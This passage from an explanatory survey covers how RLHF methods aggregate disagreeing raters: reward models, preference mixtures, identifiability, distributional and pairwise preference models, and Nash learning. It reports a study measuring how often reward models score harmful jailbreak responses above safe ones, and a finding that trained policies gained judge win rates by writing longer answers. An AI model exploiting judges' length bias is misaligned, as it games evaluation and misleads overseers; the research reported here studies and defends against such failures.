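| Reward-model training and direct preference optimization | above F, at most F² | can grow exponentially with γ |

With γ at 4.6, Nash-based training guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. If the policy may move any distance, reward-model training guarantees at least 18%. The 18% guarantee assumes that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same source. If developers choose the pairs in some other way, the distortion of reward-model training can be unbounded.

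F measures how much the curve from utility gaps to win rates bends. Suppose 2.3% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits 50-50, because the curve flattens for strong preferences. Yet A's average utility is 2.3 times that of any other response. If there are many responses, no method that uses only these even splits is likely to find A. But the absolute loss here is only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high ratio doesn't always mean that users lose much.

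Nash-based training loses performance to the bend in the curve only once, because its policy wins at least half its comparisons against the best permitted policy. Reward-model training judges each response by its results against all the others, so it can lose performance to the bend twice, which produces the square.

The exponential bound has another cause, a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the policy can write. With γ at 4.6, suppose 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A beats C 4.6% of the time and B beats C 4.9% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B gets a slightly higher score than A, although users comparing A and B directly would prefer A 70% of the time. If the starting model almost never writes C, a policy that must stay close to it has to choose between A and B. Strong optimisation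 then favours B, even though its average utility is less than a fifth of A's.

The example works only if the starting model gives C almost no probability. C's score is about three points above the others, so with β at 0.1 training would multiply its odds by about ten trillion, and the trained model would otherwise almost always produce C. In practice, the compared responses often come from the model being trained or one like it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-model training can be when the compared responses come from exactly the starting model.

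A trained model can also serve users well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash-based training covers the whole population and does not extend to subgroups of users.

### When standard training follows the majority

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why standard training has worked well despite these results. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to a prompt. The fitted scores then satisfy two criteria from voting theory. The first is the majority consistency described earlier, and the second is that a response that wins all its comparisons, known as a Condorcet winner, must get the highest score.

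With four responses and one judgement per pair, a response that beats all the others has three wins, and no other response can have more than two. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their number of wins, so the unbeaten response comes first.

But only one rater judges each pair, so the majority in this theorem is that rater's judgement. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A to B and 60% prefers A to C. If a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. The theorem guarantees that training respects the recorded labels, which may differ from what most people prefer.

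The assumption about labels is fairly realistic. Each InstructGPT ranking came from a single rater, and paying a second rater for every comparison would roughly double the cost. Other datasets, such as MultiPref and Community Alignment, include several raters' judgements of the same comparison by design. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard training "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. In the theorem, each response also has its own free score, whereas a real reward model learns from many similar prompts judged by different people. It may therefore average their preferences even if no two people judged the same pair.

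When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's choice. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which orders responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Given complete rankings and free scores, this method satisfies both criteria and respects unanimous preferences. In the example where standard training put B first, majority training would put A first, since A beats both rivals.

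Majority labels worsen the concentration described earlier. They turn a 51-49 split into a 100% preference, and if the labels agree with a ranking, the best-fitting score gaps grow without limit unless something constrains them. The policy will then write the majority's choice almost every time, even where nearly half of raters disagree.

### Experiments on groups of raters

Two 2026 experiments compared pooled reward models with separate ones and reached different results. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) used a controlled setting with distinct groups and noiseless choices. Training a separate reward model for each group raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Groups are unusually easy to separate in this setting,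 so the gains would probably be smaller with real raters.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found almost no gain from training separate reward models for two clusters of its 21 raters. The pooled model picked the preferred response 52.1% of the time, and the separate models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three were barely better than chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much pooling reduces the accuracy of a reward model that works.

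In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how differences between groups of raters affect trained language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts related to gender, then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberal raters' judgements scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters', and models trained on White raters' judgements scored nearly 5 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

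These differences are evidence that the choice of raters affects the model. Each model learned from one group, so the differences don't measure what a minority loses when its ratings are pooled with everyone else's. Even within each group, agreement about toxicity was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, and using only responses on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Requiring agreement may have done worst partly because it left much less data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, but averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the information lost in a majority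 vote probably matters too. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the finished models, and its scores do not show whether the raters in the minority would have preferred the results.

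## Models that replace the single score

A developer who gives up on one score per response can fit several scores, add information to the score, or model preferences between pairs without any score. Each option fixes only some of the failures described so far.

### Several groups, each with its own scores

A mixture of Plackett-Luce models supposes that rankings come from k unobserved groups. Group c supplies a share α of them and follows its own Plackett-Luce model, so the probability of a ranking σ is

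$$P(\sigma)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\alpha_c\,P_c(\sigma).$$

With k = 3, this formula reproduces the earlier pool of three groups exactly, including its majority cycle.

To fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, we need the groups' scores to work out which group each rater belongs to, but we also need the memberships to estimate the scores. *Expectation-maximisation* alternates between the two. It starts from a guess at each group's scores and calculates the probability that each ranking came from each group. It then refits each group's scores, weighting each ranking by its probability of coming from that group, and repeats both steps until the scores barely change.

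Suppose the current estimates for two equally common groups give A, B and C weights of 9, 3 and 1 in the first group and 1, 3 and 9 in the second. The ranking A, B, C then has probability 27/52 in the first group and 1/52 in the second, so the probability that it came from the first group is 27/28, or about 0.96. The next refit counts it as 0.96 of a ranking for the first group and 0.04 for the second.

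*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each ranking to a group separately. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assigns whole raters, by multiplying the probabilities of all of a rater's choices. Combining choices gives much stronger evidence about which group a rater belongs to. If one group prefers long responses 75% of the time and the other 25%, a single choice of a long response favours the first group by 3 to 1, but eight such choices out of ten favour it by 729 to 1. Assigning raters also captures lasting differences between people, whereas groups of rankings could just as well come from one person who applies a different principle each time.

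According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), several recent extensions of direct preference optimization use this kind of alternation to infer types of rater and train a policy for each. The alternation can settle on a poor answer, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the starting guess. They also expect real tastes to vary continuously, which would make any set of discrete groups an approximation.

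### How long the rankings must be

Two different mixtures can fit the same data perfectly, and then no fitting method can tell which is right. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible populations:

- Half the raters rank A, B, C, D, and half rank B, A, D, C.
- Half the raters rank A, B, D, C, and half rank B, A, C, D.

If each rater ranks only three of the four responses, both populations produce the same data. For example, when raters rank A, B and C, half the raters in each population give the order A, B, C and half give B, A, C. Only a ranking of all four responses shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

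Li and colleagues adapt a 2016 result by Zhao, Piech and Xia to prove that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce models is not identifiable from rankings of m responses if m ≤ 2k − 1. Identifying two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying four groups requires at least eight.

The proof uses a special case in which each group gives every response except A the same score. The probability of a ranking then depends only on A's place, so m numbers, one for each place, describe each group completely. If 2k is larger than m, any 2k such lists are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with positive and negative coefficients equals zero. Putting the groups with positive coefficients in one mixture and those with negative coefficients in another gives two mixtures that assign the same probability to every ranking.

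Here is a case with three responses and two groups, where B and C always have equal scores:

| | Share of raters | Chance that they rank A first |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | 18/35 | 20% |
| | 17/35 | 70% |
| Mixture 2 | 11/35 | 10% |
| | 24/35 | 60% |

Under both mixtures, A comes first in 44.3% of complete rankings, second in 25.7% and last in 30.0%. Even a million rankings of these responses would not be enough to tell the two mixtures apart.

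This worst-case proof shows that some mixtures cannot be recovered, but not how many. When four groups rank four responses, the model has 12 free scores and three free group shares, while the rankings have 23 free probabilities, so simple counting does not rule out recovery in typical cases. Recovery is much harder from pairs. With two groups and one pair, the model must estimate two score gaps and a share from a single win rate.

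### Why three responses can be enough

Chidambaram and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They use a theorem from econometrics to argue that we can recover the whole distribution of tastes, however many types it contains, if infinitely many raters each pick their favourite of three responses.

The two results rest on different assumptions. The limit of 2k − 1 applies to a fixed set of responses that each group may score in any way. Chidambaram and colleagues instead assume that a rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the rater's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. A rater's choices on one prompt therefore help predict their choices on another.

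Suppose that A in the table differs from B and C only in length, and that one response to another prompt differs from its rivals by twice as much in length. Under a linear score, every group's log odds double. Mixture 1 then predicts that raters put that response first 50.2% of the time, and mixture 2 predicts 56.9%, so the two mixtures are distinguishable from the data.

Pairs still fail under the same assumption, because two halves of the raters with opposite weights cancel out, as before. More generally, the curve from score gaps to win rates is symmetric about its midpoint:

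$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}=\frac12+\frac{x}{4}-\frac{x^3}{48}+\dots$$

The series for the win rate between two responses has only odd powers of the score gap after the constant. Averaged over raters, the win rate therefore depends on the mean of their score gaps and the mean of the cubes, but not on the mean of the squares, which measures how far raters differ. With three responses, the squares also matter. Suppose raters choose among one long response and two short ones. Half score the long one two points higher than the others, and half score it two points lower. The first half pick it 78.7% of the time and the second half 6.3%, for an average of 42.5%. Raters who scored all three equally would pick it 33.3% of the time.

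In addition to a third option, the theorem requires that the features vary freely in every direction, that the distribution of tastes not have very heavy tails, and that a rater's tastes be independent of the prompts and responses the rater sees. Hired raters who receive prompts at random may satisfy the last condition. Users of a public chatbot may violate it because they write their own prompts. For example, a nurse who asks about drug doses may well have different tastes from a student who asks for limericks.

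Collecting many comparisons from each rater could replace the third option, but each rater would have to judge at least as many varied pairs as there are features, and judge each pair enough times to estimate the probability of each choice. This is infeasible for a reward model with thousands of features.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether observed disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters or from forcing a choice on raters who would have declared a tie. Offering a tie option would at least help to separate these cases.

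Chidambaram and colleagues tested the third option on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". For each personality, the table gives the share of test choices that the best-matching model predicted correctly.

| Training method | Type 1 (30%) | Type 2, its opposite (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
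| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Mixture, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Mixture, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using three options improved the results for the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between their results and those in the last row remained. The models in that row also had plenty of data. In a second simulation, based on opinion polls in four countries, each rater answered 32 questions, and the mixture's accuracy was within three points of the single model's in every country.

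### Adding responses that nobody judged

Most existing datasets contain short rankings, so Li and colleagues lengthen them. Their method, MoPLEx, has a language model write extra responses to each prompt and places these, in no particular order, below the ones that raters ranked. They prove that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least k extra responses and their scores all differ within each group.

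The theorem applies to raters who could have placed any response at any rank. Real raters never saw the extra responses, and Li and colleagues assume that raters would have ranked them last. As a check, they scored the extra responses with ranking models trained on the original data. More than 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two. Still, the extra responses add only an assumption about raters, which is the same for every group, so they cannot supply the missing information about who prefers C to D.

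The method nevertheless did much better than its rivals in two tests.

| | UltraFeedback, 4 groups | Persona, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings assigned to the right group, best rival | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Rankings assigned to the right group, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Pairs in the right order, best rival | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs in the right order, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise the gains as 43.7% for clustering and 15.2% for ranking, both in percentage points. The clustering figure is the gap on UltraFeedback alone, and the ranking figure is the average of the two gaps in accuracy. Guessing would assign a quarter of the UltraFeedback rankings to the correct cluster, so the rival mixtures had found almost none of the cluster structure.

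None of this is evidence about human raters, because UltraFeedback consists of AI ratings and the users in Persona are synthetic profiles. The four "groups" in UltraFeedback are the criteria of helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues kept only the prompts on which these criteria produced different rankings, where a single score was bound to do badly. The tests show that the method can separate groups that are known to exist, but people may not fall into such groups.

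MoPLEx's ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 75.0% to 70.7% without the extra responses. It fell to 65.5% when the extra responses were kept but a single Plackett-Luce model replaced the mixture, so the mixture mattered more. The mixture worked fairly well on rankings of four responses, although the theoretical minimum for four groups is eight. On truthfulness, however, a rival model with a single score ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.5% for MoPLEx.

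Fitting k groups requires calculating k × m scores for every ranking of m responses. Li and colleagues reduce the memory and time needed by calculating a few scores exactly and extrapolating the rest from their gradients. On Persona, exact training ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte processor when rankings had more than 20 responses. Calculating only two scores exactly cut memory use to about a third and running time to about half.

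The method infers a ranking's group from the ranking itself, so for a new user who has ranked nothing, it can only estimate group membership from each group's overall share. A developer must therefore collect some judgements from each new user or train one policy for everybody.

### Telling the reward model which principle or rater applies

Sometimes the developer has recorded the groups, so they don't need to be inferred. The reward model can then take the principle or the rater's identity as an extra input. In the earlier example, raters compared A with B and B with C for helpfulness but A with C for harmlessness, and their pooled labels formed a cycle. A reward model that takes the principle as input can give each response one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and so fit those labels exactly.

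Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the harm done by pooling judgements made under two different principles. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

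| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness resisted almost every jailbreak but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Keeping two scores preserves both abilities, but the policy needs one objective, so the developer has to choose weights. Suppose a harmful response scores two points higher than the alternative on helpfulness and three points lower on harmlessness. The harmful response wins only if harmlessness gets less than 40% of the weight. Pooling the labels also weights the two criteria, implicitly, by the number of labels of each kind.

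Chidambaram and colleagues also point out that ratings on several principles are more expensive to collect than a single choice, and that developers must settle on the principles before they collect the data. Recording who the rater is instead means that developers don't have to name principles in advance. The last row of the personality table suggests how much this can help when tastes are opposed. Accuracy for the two opposed types was close to chance with a single model and above 75% once their types were known.

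Neither input helps with raters whose priorities change from pair to pair, as those of some of May's students seem to have done.

### Predicting a spread of scores

If nobody recorded the principle or the rater, the reward model can at least estimate how much they matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version gives each response a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts

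$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Thurstone's model is the special case in which every response has the same σ. Another version, called categorical, divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts the probability that a response's score falls on each.

Letting σ vary relaxes strong stochastic transitivity. In the earlier essay example, C is a copy of B with a spelling mistake, and A is in another style. Raters might prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 95% and A to C only 57%. The normal version can reproduce all three figures if A's σ is about 46 times that of B and C. It cannot produce a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The categorical version can produce one, as in the earlier example where the independent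 scores of a plain answer, a risky joke and an unusual approach formed a cycle.

The predicted spreads revealed when data combined judgements made under different principles. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. With the version that predicts a normal distribution of scores, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

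They then used the spread to resist jailbreaks, ranking each response by the first percentile of its predicted scores instead of the average. For a normal distribution, that percentile is μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −2.7, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 0.5, so the refusal ranks higher.

In this 2023 experiment, the categorical version had a jailbreak rate of 32.1% when it ranked responses by their average scores and 13.4% when it used the first percentile. The same change lowered the normal version's rate less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. The standard reward model's rate was 25.1%. The categorical version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The test measured which of two prepared responses the reward models scored higher, so it doesn't show how a policy trained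 on them would behave, and jailbreaks have changed since 2023.

Caution of this kind also penalises any response that divides raters, whatever the reason. For example, information about the Pell Grant, which poorer applicants need and richer ones find irrelevant, would lose more points than it does under an ordinary score.

The method can also mistake division among raters for indifference. If raters split evenly on every pair, equal means fit the data perfectly, whatever the spreads. The model can infer a spread only when win rates do not follow a single curve, either on the prompt itself or on other prompts from which it can generalise.

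### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A more radical change is to predict each preference directly, for example with a network that reads both responses and outputs the probability that the first wins. Such a network can represent any pattern of preferences, but it must run once for every pair, or 435 times for 30 responses. Its output may also depend on the order of the two responses.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call a general preference model. It gives each response a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and calculates log odds from two embeddings with a fixed formula. In the simplest case, each response has two numbers, u and v, and the log odds that A beats B are

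$$\ell_{AB}=u_A v_B-v_A u_B.$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign. If v equals 1 for every response, the formula reduces to the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

When v varies, cycles become possible. We can picture each embedding as an arrow from the origin. The formula then gives the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. If three arrows have equal length and are 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. When each arrow has length 0.39, each of these win rates is 53.3%, as in the pool of three groups.

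Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings with enough dimensions can reproduce any set of log odds. The number of dimensions that guarantees this grows with the number of responses, whereas the models in their experiments used between two and eight.

The first test of the general model used artificial cycles, built from UltraFeedback's AI ratings by using different criteria for different comparisons. The general model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in such a cycle right, so the best possible score for Bradley-Terry was about 67%. The test confirms that the general model can learn cycles, but it did not measure how often people's preferences form them.

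On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best general model scored 82.3% with a small language model as its base, 7.44 points more than Bradley-Terry. With a larger base, it scored 91.9%, a gain of 1.34 points. Cycles cannot explain these gains directly, because each RewardBench comparison involves only two responses, one better and one worse, and a cycle needs at least three. The extra numbers may make the model easier to train or more flexible, and the small gain with the larger base fits that explanation.

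Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each model and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge their answers. In all 12 comparisons, policies trained with the general model had higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the general model's policies wrote longer ones. After a correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry policies in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In one case, switching from Bradley-Terry to the general model raised the raw win rate from 44.2% to 48.3% but lowered the corrected rate from 42.2% to 37.7%. On this evidence, replacing Bradley-Terry with a more flexible model did not clearly improve the trained policy.

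### Nash learning

A model of pairs gives the policy no reward to maximise, because how good a response is depends on its rival. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, turns training into a game between two policies. It looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where P is the probability that raters prefer a response from π to one from π′. Both players have the same options, so the solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

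Take the pool in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 53.3% of the time. Let the policy write them with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates against an opponent that always writes the same response are:

| Opponent always writes | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 50% + 3.3% × (c − b) |
| B | 50% + 3.3% × (a − c) |
| C | 50% + 3.3% × (b − a) |

To avoid losing to any of the three responses, the policy needs c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if a, b and c are equal, so the policy must write each response a third of the time. This is true for majorities of any size, as long as all three are the same size.

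When the majorities differ in size, the responses get unequal shares of the mix. In the earlier example with two groups, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 51% and C beat A 54.5%. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 69% and A and C get about 15% each. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons would put C first, because C has the highest average win rate.

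Nash learning does not always preserve variety. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single response if and only if that response beats every other by a majority. A majority of 51% is enough, and the policy then never writes what the other 49% of raters prefer. This holds even when other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, the policy always writes a fourth response that beats all three in the cycle.

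Liu and colleagues also prove that if a fixed number of raters each draw a ranking from one Plackett-Luce model, a response that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. Liu and colleagues see this as good for minority preferences. But the variety in the policy's responses depends on the small number of raters. In a large enough sample from the same population, the response with the highest score would beat all the others, and the policy would produce only that response.

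In practice, developers add a penalty to Nash learning, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, as they do in standard training. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, and the starting model writes both equally often, the odds of writing A become exp((p − ½)/β). With p at 55% and β at 0.1, the trained model writes A 62% of the time, compared with 88% under standard training. Much of this difference arises because Nash learning maximises a win rate, which changes about a quarter as fast as log odds near 50%. A smaller β would make the model favour A more strongly again.

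In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, but computing its solution is harder than maximising a reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) explains that methods whose final policy reliably converges usually have to sample from a blend of the current policy and the starting model, which is difficult for language models.

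### Moving from one response to the next

Koriyama and Liang propose an alternative that needs no opponent. Start with a response x from the original model, then replace it with a response y drawn with probability

$$P(x\to y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where U is larger the more raters prefer y to x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current response. Its long-run distribution is the new policy.

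If Bradley-Terry holds and U is the log odds of preferring y to x, then U is the score of y minus the score of x. The score of x cancels when we divide by Z, so the next response does not depend on the current one. A single step then gives exactly the policy that standard training would reach with β = 1.

When the preferences contain cycles, the chain needs more steps to approach its long-run distribution. Koriyama and Liang bound its speed using a measure of how cyclic the preferences are. This measure is at least a third of the largest cycle sum over three responses and at most the full sum. In the pool of three groups, the measure is 0.134, and each step removes at least 87% of the remaining distance to the long-run distribution. If the starting probabilities are equal, that distribution is the equal mix that Nash learning also finds.

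Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic structure is weak, the Markov chain and Nash learning give nearly the same policy, and both stay close to standard training on each response's average preference score. They illustrate this in a simulation with 20 options. In the Chatbot Arena votes, only 4.2% of the squared log odds were cyclic. If preferences on a single prompt have a similarly small cyclic share, and no small set of responses is far more cyclic than the rest, replacing the score with either method would change the policy little.

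The chain can also refine an answer while a person waits. Suppose three raters' rankings of three responses form a cycle. A rater who asks for independent draws from an equal mix of the responses needs three draws on average to see their favourite. If the system instead always moves to the response that most raters prefer to the current one, the average is two. Showing the three responses in random order without repeats also takes two on average, so the chain does no better than that in this example. The method requires a model that can take one response and write another that people are likely to prefer, but developers need to build it only once.

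### Whose preferences count, and how much

Each method described here leads to a policy and uses a different rule to settle disagreements between raters. Suppose 90% of raters score A one point above B, and 10% score B two points above A. Maximising the average score, the target that Shirali and colleagues defend, favours A. Nash learning also favours A, because about 67% of choices go to A. If the minority scored B ten points above A instead of two, the average would favour B, but Nash learning would still favour A.

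After fitting their groups, Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the score it loses compared with the policy that would suit it best. In the original example, if the penalty is ignored, this policy writes A a third of the time, and each group loses two-thirds of a point. Group size doesn't affect the result, so 10% of raters have as much influence as 90%. The largest regret fell from 3.18 with a single model for everyone to 1.73 with this rule in one simulation, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the other. Whether that is fairer depends on whether a small group with strong preferences deserves the same protection as a large one, which comparisons of responses can't settle.

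Better data cannot settle the groups' shares either. A mixture model estimates the proportion of judgements each group supplied, which depends on whom the developer hired and how much each person worked. The groups' proportions among users of the finished model may be quite different.

Training a separate policy for each group or user avoids the compromise when a response affects only the person who asked for it. For example, one user can get short recipes and another long ones. Separate policies do not work for a request to write a convincing fake message from somebody's bank, because the response also affects the person who would receive the message, and that person never ranked any responses.
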